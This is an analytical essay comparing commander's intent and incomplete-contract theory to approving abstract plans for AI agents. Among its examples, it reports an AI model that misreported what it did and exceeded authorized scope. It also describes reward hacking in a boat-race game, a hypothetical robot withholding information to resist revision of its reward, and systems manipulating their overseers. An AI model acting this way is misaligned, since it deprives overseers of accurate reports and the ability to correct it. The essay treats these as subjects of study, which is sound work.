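# Commander's intent and incomplete contracts as precedents for approving abstract AI plans

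## What it means to approve a plan before its details are settled

People often approve a plan while parts of it are still undecided. A general orders a division to take a bridge and leaves the route to the division's commander. A company signs a ten-year supply contract that cannot list every event that might occur in that time. Someone who gives an AI system a long task may accept an outline of the main steps and never see the many smaller choices beneath them. Armies and businesses have long approved plans this way and have developed safeguards for doing so. Armies use commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state, to guide subordinates when the plan no longer fits. Businesses have developed ways to manage incomplete contracts, which do not say what each party must do in every event that may occur. Whether such safeguards would also work for AI depends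 on their underlying assumptions about whoever carries out the plan.

The approver is whoever accepts the plan and bears its results, such as a commander, a buyer, or a human overseeing an AI. The agent is whoever fills in the plan's details and carries it out, such as a subordinate officer, a contractor, or an AI system. An abstract plan fixes the aims and main steps but leaves details open, and a detailed version is one complete way of filling them in. Approval does not shift the burden of a bad outcome to the agent. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019), for example, states that commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility.

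### One plan, 1,024 versions

Suppose a hospital director approves a plan to move patient records to a new computer system. The plan leaves five choices to the project manager: the supplier, the week of the move, the order of the departments, the backup method and the test of the copied records. Each choice has four options, so the abstract plan covers 4⁵ = 1,024 detailed versions. Ten of them would permanently destroy records, and the director would be content with any of the other 1,014.

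The director has accepted every version in the set, but only one will happen. The risk of approving the plan depends on how the manager picks that version.

| How the agent picks | Chance of an unacceptable version |
|---|---|
| At random | 10 in 1,024, or about 1% |
| By the director's aims, knowing how each version turns out | 0% |
| By a score of its own that is highest on the ten | 100% |
| By that same score, but looking at only 20 random versions | About 18% |

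An agent can land in the third row without any malice. The manager might earn a bonus for speed, and the ten unacceptable versions might also be the ten fastest. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes the same problem in a boat-racing video game. OpenAI rewarded a learning system for the points it earned, and the system scored well by circling the targets that gave points, without ever finishing the race. As the fourth row shows, if an agent scores higher for the wrong versions, a more thorough search makes the outcome worse, because the agent is more likely to find one of the ten.

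The director could inspect some versions before approving the plan. If the director draws 20 at random, the chance that all 20 are acceptable is 1,014/1,024 × 1,013/1,023 and so on for twenty factors, or about 82%. The chance of seeing at least one bad version is therefore only 18%. To raise that chance to 95%, the director would have to read 264 versions, roughly a quarter of the set. If the sample contains no bad versions, they are probably rare, which is reassuring if the agent chooses at random. It is much less reassuring if the agent's score leads it to the rare bad ones.

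Reviewing the options one at a time would not help either. Each option occurs in 256 detailed versions, and only ten versions in the whole set are bad, so no option can be bad in itself. The same holds for any combination of three options from three different choices, which still leaves 16 versions. The fault appears only once at least four of the five choices are settled, when the manager is already well into the work.

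### Three ways approval can still be sound

The hospital loses its records only if the plan permits an unacceptable version, the agent chooses that version, and nobody corrects the choice in time. Approval is sound if any one of these conditions does not hold.

Computer scientists have studied the first two conditions closely. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024) concerns planners that work out broad steps first and fill in the small ones later. It proves that if the broad description is a sound abstraction of the detailed one, any broad plan that reaches its goal has at least one detailed version that also reaches it. The planner can find that version step by step, without backtracking. That guarantee is enough for a planner that fills in its own details. Marthi, Russell and Wolfe call the underlying assumption angelic, since it supposes that whoever settles the open choices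 will do so in the planner's best interest. An approver who leaves the details to an agent has no assurance that the plan will reach its goal unless the agent chooses well.

Morgan, in *The Shadow Knows*, describes the opposite assumption, common in the study of program correctness, that a "demon" takes the worst alternative wherever the program leaves a choice. A plan that is safe against the demon is safe with any agent that keeps to it. The hospital's plan would pass the angelic test even if 1,023 of its versions were bad, but it would fail the demonic test if a single version were.

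The demonic test also has a gap, which Morgan calls the refinement paradox. Suppose an instruction allows a program to display any number it likes, while another number in its memory must stay secret. Displaying the secret number obeys the instruction. The traditional rules for comparing a program with its specification accept this, because they cover only the values a program may produce, not what an observer learns from them. Morgan repairs the rules by requiring every permitted version to preserve the observer's ignorance as well. Similarly, when an approver claims that every version of a plan is acceptable, the claim covers only the harms that came to mind when the plan's limits were set.

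Correction instead allows bad choices and tries to catch them, so the chance of harm is the chance of a bad choice multiplied by the chance that it goes uncorrected. Suppose a check at the hospital reliably catches nine of the ten bad versions. The protection this gives also depends on how the agent chooses. If the agent chooses at random, the risk falls from 10 in 1,024 to 1 in 1,024. But if the agent knows about the check and still scores highest on the tenth version, it will choose that version.

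### Two traditions of leaving details open

The director could avoid all of this by settling the five choices in advance. Armies and businesses have mostly concluded that they cannot do the equivalent, or that it would cost too much.

The military tradition is Prussian in origin. The U.S. Army traces it to the reforms that followed Prussia's defeat by Napoleon at Jena in 1806, which its manual misdates to 1809. In this account, reformers from Gerhard von Scharnhorst to Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the general staff in 1857, came to see that commanders in the field often understood a battle better than the staff did. The historian David Stahel, in *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, describes a less direct development that began in 1858, when Prince William became regent and appointed Albrecht von Roon to reorganise a very rigid army. Under a cabinet order that December, generals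 were to oppose premature intervention by superiors.

The idea met serious resistance from the "normal-tacticians", who doubted that an army could coordinate complex infantry attacks if junior officers were free to improvise. The field manual of 1888 still committed the army to independence, but by Stahel's account the idea prevailed in the theoretical debate only around the time of the 1906 drill regulations. The debate became vigorous again between the world wars, when some officers held that radio had reduced the need for independence. Practice never quite matched the doctrine. A German training document of 1944 put adherence to orders at 95% and deviation at 5%, while some senior commanders used their freedom to go well beyond what their superiors intended. The principle has nonetheless spread widely, and NATO's main statement of doctrine, *AJP-01*, now lists mission command among its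 tenets.

In *The Nature of the Firm*, the economist Coase (1937) asked why companies exist if markets can coordinate production. Part of his answer concerns long contracts. The longer a contract runs, the harder it is for the buyer to know what to ask for, so the contract states only the limits of what the supplier must do, with "the exact details being left until a later date". Similarly, in an employment contract, the worker agrees to obey directions within certain limits. In *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, Simon (1951) modeled when people would rationally prefer an employment contract to a sales contract, and how far an employer's authority should then extend.

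Oliver Williamson took up the problem in a 1971 paper on why firms make some things themselves and buy others. His Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (Williamson, 2009), gives two premises. The first is that all complex contracts are incomplete because human foresight is limited. The second is that a party may abandon the spirit of cooperation when something unexpected raises the stakes. Formal theory still dealt only with complete contracts when Oliver Hart and Sanford Grossman began work on the problem in 1983. In *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) recalls that they came to see the critical question as "who has the right to decide about the missing things?" They called this right the residual control right. Their 1986 paper and a 1990 paper by Hart and John Moore built a theory of ownership on it.

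The two traditions differ on who settles the details left open. In Coase's firm, the buyer settles them later, and the supplier may not care which course the buyer picks. In mission command, the subordinate decides, often before the commander could hear of them. An AI system working from an approved outline is much more like the subordinate.

Commanders and contracting parties leave gaps for many of the same reasons. One is local knowledge. The Small Wars Journal quotes Adolf von Schell, a German officer at the U.S. Army's infantry school in the 1930s, who explained that only the commander on the ground could judge conditions correctly. Another is speed, since no single person can keep up with all the decisions that combat demands. A third is that unforeseen events can upset a plan. Moltke trusted no plan of operations beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. Similarly, Hadfield-Menell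 and Hadfield imagine a contract to deliver peas next Tuesday for a fixed price, which looks complete until a hurricane destroys the crop.

Economists most often emphasize the cost of writing a complete contract. Somebody has to think of each contingency, draft a term for it and be able to prove in court that it occurred, which is often not worth the effort. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI designers face the same problem. The reward function, which scores an AI system's behaviour during training, serves as the contract, and it too will omit things that people care about. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, whose possible outputs are too numerous for anyone to specify the right reward for each.

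If an approver leaves a choice to the agent because the agent has more local knowledge, the approver may not know enough to tell whether the agent chose well.

### What approval assumes about the agent

How much protection a safeguard gives depends on five properties of the agent. They are easy to confuse because a trustworthy human colleague usually has all five.

The agent ranks the versions by its aims, which need not match the approver's exactly. The hospital's manager may care more about speed than the director does, and this does no harm as long as the version the manager likes best is one of the 1,014.

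The manager needs to know both how each version of the plan will turn out and what the approver would object to. A manager with excellent aims who cannot tell the ten bad versions from the rest is no safer than one who picks at random.

The size of the set depends on how many actions are possible. The figure of 1,024 assumes that the director has thought of every option. If the manager can find one more for each choice, there are 3,125 versions, including 2,101 that the director has never considered.

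Sensitivity to sanctions is how much the prospect of reward or punishment changes what the agent does. A manager with poor aims may still choose well for fear of dismissal, if the manager wants to keep the job and expects the director to find out about a bad choice.

The last property is the ability to resist correction by hiding a choice, delaying the approver or making the choice hard to undo. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield distinguish two degrees of strategic behaviour in AI. A weakly strategic system has a stated reward that differs from what people value, so it does well by its own measure even at their expense. A strongly strategic system could also rewrite its reward function, alter its hardware or manipulate the people in charge. They also describe a robot that predicts its designer will revise its reward and withholds information to keep the old one. In that case, the director could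 have the right and the time to stop the move but lack the information that would have prompted the decision.

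## How commander's intent limits a subordinate's choices

An army that leaves details to its subordinates must still limit their choices. In mission command, the commander's intent sets most of those limits. The U.S. Army explains how in its 2019 manual, ADP 6-0. That edition still appears to be current, as the *Army Doctrine Publications (ADP) Crosswalk Table* (2026), an unofficial draft from USAREUR-AF, the Army's headquarters for Europe and Africa, listed no newer one in March 2026.

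### Purpose, key tasks and end state

A statement of intent can cover an operation's purpose, its key tasks and its end state. The purpose is the reason for the operation, stated in terms of the higher commander's goals. Key tasks are what the force as a whole must do, such as control a piece of ground, and the commander gives the reason for each. The end state is the set of conditions the commander wants when the operation ends, including where friendly forces stand in relation to the enemy, the terrain and civilians.

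The purpose and end state matter most once the plan has failed. Suppose a general orders a division to take a bridge so that a second division can cross the river by Friday, and the enemy destroys the bridge on Wednesday. The division can no longer carry out the order, but a commander who knows its purpose can look for a ford or have engineers build a crossing. If the end state includes an undamaged town on the far bank, the commander also knows not to shell the town to clear the crossing.

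The Army wants a commander's intent to be easy to remember for soldiers two levels down. A battalion commander's intent should therefore reach the platoons, so a platoon leader who loses contact with the company can still work towards what the battalion needs. Each commander's intent must also fit within the intent of the commander two levels up. Commanders write their intent themselves, deliver it in person when they can, and try to keep it to a brief paragraph.

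In practice, many commanders write long intent statements. Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies decision-making, collected 97 statements that ranged from 21 to 484 words. In one long statement from the Army's National Training Center in California, a brigade commander mostly told each unit how to fight. That left little room to adapt, because a unit that missed the listed steps would also fail the intent. When a battalion commander later asked for clarification, the brigade commander said that unless the battalion got its part right, another task force would not get through. That one sentence gave the battalion a purpose to pursue even if the plan changed.

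The hospital director in the earlier example could also write an intent that every patient record must be complete and readable on the new system when the move is over. This would rule out all ten bad versions of the plan, even though the director does not know which they are. Banning particular options could not do that, because no single option made those versions bad. But the project manager still has to work out which versions destroy records and care enough to avoid them.

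### What a mission order contains and omits

A mission order combines the commander's intent with the mission, the grouping of units, a broad concept of the operation, a task for each unit and as few coordinating instructions as possible. Each task states who, what, when, where and why, with the most emphasis on why. The order does not specify how subordinates should carry out their tasks, and it omits anything that is in the unit's standard procedures or commonly understood across the force.

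An order can be much shorter if its readers already know what it leaves out. A trained company needs no instructions on how to post sentries, treat prisoners or report casualties. A newcomer given the same order would have to make many more choices, with much less knowledge to guide them.

The right amount of detail also varies within a single operation. In an air assault, the flight and landing need precise timing, while the ground fighting that follows needs less. Moshe Dayan, Israel's chief of staff, coordinated too little in the Sinai campaign of 1956. Commanders received a target, a route and 48 hours to reach the Suez Canal, and once, one brigade watched while two others fought for an objective. Dayan later blamed the absence of a strong controlling hand. The brigades' choices affected one another, so the operation could go wrong even if each brigade followed its own orders.

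### Grant's letter and Sherman's plan

The U.S. Army reprints parts of two letters from the American Civil War to illustrate a good commander's intent. On 4 April 1864, Ulysses S. Grant, who commanded all the Union armies, wrote to William T. Sherman that he wanted all parts of the army to work together, "somewhat towards a common centre". Sherman was to move against Joseph E. Johnston's Confederate army, break it up, push as far as possible into enemy territory and damage the Confederacy's war resources. Grant assigned this work without laying down a plan of campaign, and would leave Sherman "free to execute it in your own way", but he asked to see Sherman's plan as early as possible.

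Sherman replied six days later. He restated the main aim and promised not to let side issues draw him off it. He also added the task of keeping Johnston always too busy to send any part of his force against Grant or Nathaniel Banks, another Union general. Grant does not mention this task in the passages that the Army reprints, but Sherman could work it out from the purpose. The Union armies were to press the enemy together, and that would fail if a Confederate army had troops to spare.

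The added task rules out some plans that would otherwise look acceptable. For example, Sherman could have struck Johnston hard, then paused for a month to wreck railways and depots while Johnston sent a corps to Virginia. He would have damaged Johnston's army and the war resources, as Grant asked, but undermined the campaign.

Grant asked Sherman for a plan so he could check Sherman's understanding before the fighting began. Armies now do much the same with backbriefs, in which subordinates explain their plans to the commander. Grant still had no way to check how Sherman would handle events that neither of them foresaw, but he knew Sherman well after two years of fighting together. The Army chose their letters because intent worked in this case, so they show how it works under favourable conditions.

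### When a subordinate must depart from orders

The Army uses the term "disciplined initiative" for a subordinate's duty to act when orders no longer fit. The subordinate follows the plan until it no longer suits the situation, for example because the enemy has done something unforeseen, a more serious threat has appeared, or an opportunity offers a better chance of success than the original plan. How the subordinate should then respond depends mainly on how urgent the situation is.

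| Situation | What the subordinate should do |
|---|---|
| Orders still fit | Follow them |
| Orders no longer fit, and there is time to ask | Describe the new situation and recommend a course of action |
| Orders no longer fit, and the commander is out of reach or the chance will pass | Depart from the orders within the intent, and report when able |
| Unsure whether to ask or act | Act, if the action is within the intent |

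Before acting, the subordinate considers whether the action will further the higher commander's intent and whether its benefits outweigh the risk of disrupting coordination with the rest of the operation. When there is time, asking first lets the commander judge how the action would affect other units and arrange support.

The Army uses the July 1943 landings in Sicily as its example of acting without asking permission. About 3,400 American paratroopers were to form a buffer ahead of a seaborne assault, but winds of up to 40 knots scattered them far from their drop zones. The plan for the drop had failed, but its purpose of shielding the landing still applied. Without waiting to regroup, small groups cut communication lines, set up roadblocks and attacked nearby enemy positions. Some German reports put their numbers at ten times the true figure.

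The Army requires departure in such cases, and its 1941 manual stated that inaction would warrant harsher censure than an error of judgment. This bias towards action makes sense only if subordinates usually read the intent correctly. If a wrong move does as much harm as a right move does good, and waiting only forgoes that good, acting is better on average when the subordinate is right more than half the time. If a wrong move does ten times as much harm as a right move does good, the subordinate has to be right more than ten times in eleven, or about 91% of the time.

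### How much freedom to grant

Commanders can give subordinates different amounts of freedom. The U.S. Army tells them to allow as much as acceptable risk permits, and it lists factors to consider. Some concern the operation: the enemy, the terrain, the time available, the risk, how closely units must coordinate and how much legal or ethical ambiguity there is. Others concern the people involved, including their training, cohesion, trust and shared understanding. The Army doesn't assign weights to these factors, so commanders must use their judgment to balance them. Commanders also keep some decisions entirely for themselves.

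Legal ambiguity is a reason for tighter control because a commander's intent gives little guidance on how to resolve it. The intent describes success, which an unlawful action may also achieve. Rules of engagement, which govern when soldiers may use force, therefore limit a subordinate's choices separately from the intent.

The Army lists seven principles of mission command: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. The first three are included because a statement of intent cannot supply them. A commander can write an intent or a mission order in an afternoon, but competence comes from years of schooling, exercises and varied assignments, and commanders are supposed to keep assessing it.

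Trust also takes time. Soldiers judge one another's competence, character and commitment, and the Army holds that they must see values in action before relying on them. Trust must also be mutual, because subordinates are more willing to take initiative if they believe the commander trusts them and will support them when a sound decision turns out badly.

Shared understanding starts with common doctrine and professional language, and the Army warns that it fades unless people keep talking. Newly combined units in a large war may have no shared history, so commanders must assume a basic level of competence based on the training everyone has received.

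Of the agent's five properties, an intent mostly improves its knowledge of what the approver would object to. How well the agent predicts each version's outcome depends on its competence, and whether it shares the commander's ranking of the versions depends on its character and commitment. An army has usually spent years shaping and observing a subordinate's character and commitment before giving that subordinate an important mission.

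### How often intent gets across

The Army officer Lawrence Shattuck tested how well commanders convey intent in an experiment published in *Military Review* in 2000. Four active-duty battalions took part: two armor, one mechanized infantry and one ground cavalry, each with four company commanders. The battalion commanders received a brigade order to defend a sector and prepare to counterattack, and had a week to turn it into a battalion order with a statement of intent. The company commanders then had a week to write their own orders, which they briefed back to the battalion commander. They knew only that the exercise would give the battalion practice in writing orders.

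An investigator then wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, the companies could not complete their own missions but could still achieve the battalion commander's larger objectives. In the other, they had succeeded easily and had to decide what to do next. In both cases, the intent statement contained enough information to guide them. Each battalion commander described the response he expected, each company commander said how he would respond, and the battalion commander judged whether the two matched. Sixteen company commanders each responded to two reports, for a total of 32 episodes.

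| How matches are counted | Matches out of 32 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| As the battalion commanders judged them | 17 | 53% |
| Leaving out three coincidental matches | 14 | 44% |
| Leaving out three lenient matches as well | 11 | 34% |

In the coincidental matches, the company commanders reached the expected decision only because they had misinterpreted the information. In the lenient matches, their decisions differed substantially from the expected decision, but the battalion commanders accepted them because the company commanders were "thinking along the right lines".

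Leaving out the coincidences is clearly right, since someone who succeeds through a misreading may well fail next time. The lenient matches are harder to dismiss, because Army doctrine puts understanding what outcome to achieve above agreeing on how to achieve it, so a different action might have served the intent just as well. Some of the mismatches might have been harmless for the same reason. Even so, the subordinates matched their commanders' expectations about half the time, which is weak support for a rule that favours acting when in doubt.

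The sample was small. Even if all 32 episodes were independent, 11 matches would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 52%, and the episodes may not be independent because each company commander contributed two. The company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months, and the length of service showed no clear effect. Sixteen people are too few to rule out a modest benefit from longer service together, but the result suggests that time together is not enough by itself.

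The successful company commanders began by working out where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the intent statement and recognized that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units. The unsuccessful ones generally did not refer to the statement. One decided to reposition his company when there was no time, which would have exposed its flank. A few waited for more information, while others kept to their assigned mission even though an event elsewhere threatened the battalion's larger goals. In some cases, the two commanders disagreed about the meaning of a doctrinal term, such as "delay".

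Shattuck also pointed out that commanders write an intent for the battle they expect, but subordinates need it only when the battle turns out differently. Better writing cannot remove this difficulty.

The failures in the experiment came from poor judgment, missed information, excessive caution and confusion over terms. Shattuck reported no case in which a company commander wanted a different result than the battalion commander did.

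### Do armies practise mission command?

Officers and historians have doubted that armies follow their own doctrine. The German training document of 1944 allowed only a small share for deviation, but this is weaker evidence for these doubts than it seems, because disciplined initiative also requires subordinates to follow orders that still fit the situation.

Evidence from recent peacetime practice is less favorable to the doctrine. An analysis of 52 student research projects on mission command, published in War Room (2025), the U.S. Army War College's online journal, found that the Army had struggled to apply the approach in garrison, where units do their routine work on base. The students partly blamed overly bureaucratic processes. An article from the Australian Army Research Centre warns that even practitioners can understand mission command poorly, and that it takes more than announcing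 an intent and sending people off. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 research that found considerable differences in how Western militaries apply mission command.

Better communications can discourage commanders from delegating. In a 2025 thesis summarized in a U.S. Army reading list on AI and mission command, Major Salvatore Corrado argues that senior leaders with live battlefield data feel compelled to intervene when a subordinate departs slightly from expectations. Captain Stephanie Albanese likewise warns that if AI gives every level of command the same information, senior commanders may see less need for mission command. In *Emerging Disruptive Technologies And Mission Command Principles*, however, Berntsen, Hürlimann and Kern (2026) compare American doctrine with operations from 1989 to 1993 and treat some technologies as aids to mission command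 and others as obstacles. They read the Army's 1993 revision of its operations manual as a correction in favour of mission command, informed by the experience of those years.

One reply to the doubts is that mission command works in combat. General David Perkins, who commanded a brigade in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, credited the success of the armoured "thunder runs" into Baghdad to clear intent and to superiors who trusted their subordinates' judgment. Another is that the Army has clarified its doctrine. It had used "mission command" to mean a philosophy, a system and a function, and the 2019 manual separated the three.

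Perkins was describing an operation he took part in, and the Army selected it as an example of success. The appeal to combat also conflicts with the Army's own view that units must practise mission command in garrison to build the culture they need for dangerous operations. Both replies show that mission command can work where trust and shared understanding exist, but not that these conditions are common, so it is a demanding model to copy for AI.

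### Giving an intent to a machine

Some officers already want to direct machines this way. At an Army conference in 2025, Brigadier General Travis McIntosh said that AI autonomy would become helpful "when your drones can understand commander's intent" (Defense One, 2025).

Hepworth and colleagues use the idea in a proposal called meaningful human command. It would replace meaningful human control, a common standard in debates about autonomous weapons, under which a human supervises a system directly and can intervene. They argue that such supervision gives up the speed that autonomy offers and may be impossible when an enemy disrupts communications. Under their proposal, a commander would state an intent and set limits, and the machine would decide how to act within them. The machine could also divide its mission into parts and delegate them to other machines.

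The proposal draws on an earlier assessment of which principles of mission command apply to machines. In that assessment, competence and risk acceptance apply, but mutual trust does not. The answer for shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative was "Yes and No", depending on the context. These four also do the most to keep a subordinate's choices within what the commander would accept.

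Hepworth and colleagues suggest that commanders can have confidence in a machine instead of mutual trust. This may be enough to replace the subordinate's trust in the commander, which mainly helps people overcome their fear of blame. A machine that readily takes the initiative may not need that reassurance. The commander's trust in the subordinate is harder to replace, because it rests on character and commitment as well as competence. They cite reviews which found that a robot's performance and attributes had the most influence on how far people trusted it. Good performance is evidence of competence, but it is much weaker evidence of what the machine would do when the way to score well differs from what the commander wants.

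A fictional story illustrates the proposal. A soldier needs urgent surgery, but aircraft cannot reach the area, so the commander sends the soldier to hospital on an uncrewed ground vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander chooses the one with moderate risk. The vehicle must put concealment ahead of speed and, if a deviation adds more than 5% to the travel time, must notify the commander and recommend what to do. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7%. The vehicle tries to report this, but the message fails and it takes the detour. The commander learns of the decision during the trip and approves it.

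The story scripts both the vehicle's actions and the commander's reaction, so it doesn't test whether a vehicle would misread the intent. It does raise a problem that a real test would need to address. By the Army's standard, taking the detour is sound disciplined initiative, since the commander was out of reach and the casualty could not wait. But this means the 5% limit required consultation only while the radio worked, so a vehicle with aims of its own would gain freedom every time it lost contact.

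In a more instructive example from the paper, an autonomous supply vehicle keeps following the platoon sergeant, and the soldiers could easily conclude that it has bonded with him. It actually follows him because a quirk in its reward function gives more weight to familiar data when it chooses which beacon to follow. Like the company commanders in Shattuck's coincidental matches, the vehicle behaves acceptably for now, but for a reason unrelated to what anyone intended, so its behavior could depart from that intent if circumstances changed.

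Hepworth and colleagues recognize that someone must verify that a machine responds to the same norms and context as a human subordinate. They recommend building legal, ethical and military constraints into its decisions and giving commanders realistic training with it. An article in War on the Rocks proposes that the Army also collect data on how its leaders make decisions, to help algorithms adapt to context. Such data could teach a machine what commanders usually want, but the machine might not act on that knowledge.

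### Misunderstanding an intent and not sharing it

An agent may fail to carry out an intent because it misunderstands what the approver wants, or because it understands but pursues something else. Suppose the hospital's project manager picks a version that destroys records. If the manager believed that an archive held copies, a clearer briefing might have prevented the loss. But if the manager knew the records would be lost and wanted the bonus for speed, a clearer intent would not have helped, and might have made matters worse by showing the manager which result to hide.

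A recent AI model shows how hard it can be to tell which has happened. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without human help. OpenAI confirmed the decision publicly, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had regressed in two areas, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also did worse on what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", going ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes turning to external tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

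Under mission command, subordinates sometimes have a duty to act without permission, but they must ask first if time permits and report truthfully afterwards. Someone using an AI model for office work or programming can often answer a question within minutes, so the model usually has little justification for acting without permission. An agent that acts without asking and then misreports what it did shows initiative without the discipline that mission command requires. OpenAI's decision also fits the Army's advice to grant less freedom where there is less trust.

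The scope failures may have happened because the model wrongly inferred that the user would approve, or because it gave more weight to finishing the task than to the user's permission. The dishonest reports are harder to explain as a misunderstanding of the user's intent, since users plainly want to know what a model has done, though a model can also misreport its actions by mistake.

One way to tell whether an agent departs from the approver's intent through misunderstanding or for another reason is to ask it what the approver would want in a new situation, then observe what it does in that situation. If it predicts correctly but acts otherwise when it could have complied, it probably didn't misunderstand. A wrong prediction is weaker evidence of misunderstanding, because the agent could be pretending not to know.

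Shattuck recommended a similar exercise for military units. The commander and subordinates are videotaped reasoning aloud about the same situation reports, then compare their reasoning as well as their decisions. This can reveal when they reached the same decision for different reasons, which comparing only the decisions would miss. But the exercise relies on people saying what they really think, and officers in training exercises have little reason not to. It would be less informative with a model that sometimes misreports what it has done.

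The usual military remedies (clearer statements, common terms and more practice) suit the failures that Shattuck found, because the company commanders he studied seem to have wanted what their superiors wanted. More capable AI models may need those remedies less as they get better at inferring what people want, but they will not necessarily become more willing to do it. GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable than OpenAI's earlier models, yet it was less honest than its predecessor and more likely to exceed what users had authorized.

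## How shared principles fill the gaps in a contract

Two companies that sign a contract usually have no common training or years of joint service to rely on when something unexpected happens, so some write shared principles into the contract as a substitute. *Overcoming contractual incompleteness* (Frydlinger and Hart, 2023) describes a method for doing this called formal relational contracting. The buyer and seller first agree on a shared vision for their relationship and on six guiding principles: loyalty, equity, honesty, integrity, autonomy and reciprocity. They then settle responsibilities, performance measures and prices, all of which must be consistent with the principles. When something happens that the contract doesn't cover, they use the principles to work out a response that both find reasonable.

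Guiding principles are the closest business counterpart to commander's intent, but they serve a somewhat different purpose. Both parties agree to the principles, which apply to any event, whereas a commander alone decides the intent, which describes the result of one operation. The principles also address who should bear the cost of a surprise, which matters less within an army. Loyalty means treating the other party's interests as comparable in importance to one's own, and equity means dividing resources, rights and risks in fair proportion.

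### Shading

Parties who disagree about that question can hurt each other without breaking the contract. *Contracts as Reference Points* (Hart and Moore, 2008) distinguishes performance within the letter of a contract, which a court can enforce, from performance within its spirit, which a court cannot. A judge can tell whether a wedding caterer delivered the food, but not whether the cake was any good. Hart and Moore assume that people willingly honour the spirit of a contract when they get what they feel entitled to, and quietly retaliate by holding something back when they don't, which the paper calls shading. An aggrieved caterer might skimp on ingredients or refuse to talk through a last-minute worry, and an aggrieved customer might pay late or give a bad reference.

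Hart and Moore call a contract a reference point because what people feel entitled to depends on what the contract permits. Nobody feels cheated if it allows only one outcome, but if it allows several, each party tends to feel entitled to the one that suits it best.

Suppose a buyer values a product at 100, the seller can make it for nothing, and the two leave the price open until delivery. The buyer feels entitled to a price of 0 and the seller to a price of 100. Whatever price they settle on, their grievances add up to 100. If each inflicts a loss on the other equal to half its own grievance, they destroy 50 of the 100 they could have shared. A higher price doesn't help, because it reduces the seller's grievance and increases the buyer's by the same amount. They can avoid the whole loss by fixing the price at the start, when competition from other buyers and sellers still makes it look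 fair.

Leaving details open can therefore do harm even when both sides are competent and well informed. Hart and Moore acknowledged that their assumptions about behaviour were strong and that no single experiment supported them. Hart, Fehr and Zehnder (2011) then tested them in an experiment and found that flexible contracts caused significant shading, while rigid contracts caused much less. Shading should particularly worry an approver because it affects the parts of the work that are hardest to specify or prove in court.

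### A worked example with hospital doctors

Frydlinger and Hart model a health authority that pays a group of doctors a fixed budget to look after hospital patients. The contract works as planned in the normal state, but in the abnormal state family doctors stop treating their own patients in hospital, which raises the group's workload. The contract doesn't cover this, but the authority can make a concession, such as paying for extra staff.

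Suppose a full concession would cost the authority 4 and save the doctors 6. Standard economic theory predicts that the doctors will pay the authority between 4 and 6 to make the concession, leaving both sides better off. Frydlinger and Hart rule out such payments because they doubt the doctors would pay for something they feel the authority already owes them.

If neither side cares about the other, the authority concedes nothing, and the two sides lose the net gain of 2. The doctors feel entitled to the full concession, so their grievance is 6. At a shading rate of 0.5, they retaliate by imposing a loss of 3 on the authority, which brings the total loss to 5. The authority still has no reason to give way, because it would lose 4 by conceding and loses only 3 from the shading.

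Now suppose the principles lead each side to put some weight, w, on the other's payoff when it judges what would be fair. Let g be the size of the concession, from 0 for none to 1 for a full one. Frydlinger and Hart measure each side's payoff from its own worst outcome, so the authority keeps 4(1 − g) and the doctors gain 6g. Their formula also has a curvature parameter, which determines how strongly each side prefers an even split to a larger total. With curvature 1/2, the authority chooses the g that maximizes

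(1 − w)√(4(1 − g)) + w√(6g).

The solution satisfies g/(1 − g) = (w/(1 − w))² × 6/4. With a weight of 0.25, the right-hand side is (1/3)² × 1.5 = 1/6, so the authority makes one-seventh of the full concession. The doctors swap the weights, which makes the right-hand side 3² × 1.5 = 13.5, so they think the fair concession is about 93% of the full one. The parties lose 2 × (1 − 0.143) = 1.7 from the part of the net gain they forgo and 0.5 × 6 × (0.931 − 0.143) = 2.4 from shading.

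| Weight on the other side | Concession made | Concession the doctors think fair | Gain forgone | Shading | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.25 | 14% | 93% | 1.7 | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| 0.4 | 40% | 77% | 1.2 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 60% | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

A little goodwill does not achieve much in this example. Raising the weight from 0 to 0.25 removes less than a fifth of the loss, while the smaller step from 0.25 to 0.4 removes almost twice as much. Equal weights still leave a loss of 0.8, because both sides then prefer a more even split to the largest possible total. The doctors are just as ready to retaliate in every row, but they shade less as the weight rises because the two sides' ideas of a fair concession move closer together.

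### The premise behind the principles

The losses fall only if the principles make each side give more weight to the other's payoff. Frydlinger and Hart expect this because they think most people are already inclined to follow widely accepted norms, such as being fair and not lying. Discussing these norms and writing them into a contract strengthens that inclination, which is why they describe the principles as "activated" rather than "chosen".

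They argue that the principles amplify existing goodwill, but their equations can obscure this premise. To keep the algebra simple, they set each side's weight at zero without the principles and above zero with them, which makes the principles seem to create goodwill from nothing. Suppose instead that signing the principles triples each side's weight. Parties that start at 0.1 move to 0.3, but parties that start at zero stay at zero, and their loss remains 5.

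Frydlinger and Hart also ask why the parties couldn't simply adopt a better rule, such as always making the efficient concession and splitting the gain equally. In their model, this rule would remove the whole loss if both sides accepted the result as fair. They tentatively answer that a bargaining rule doesn't motivate people by itself, while a promise to be fair draws on a norm they already feel bound by. If so, a principle's effect depends heavily on who agrees to it.

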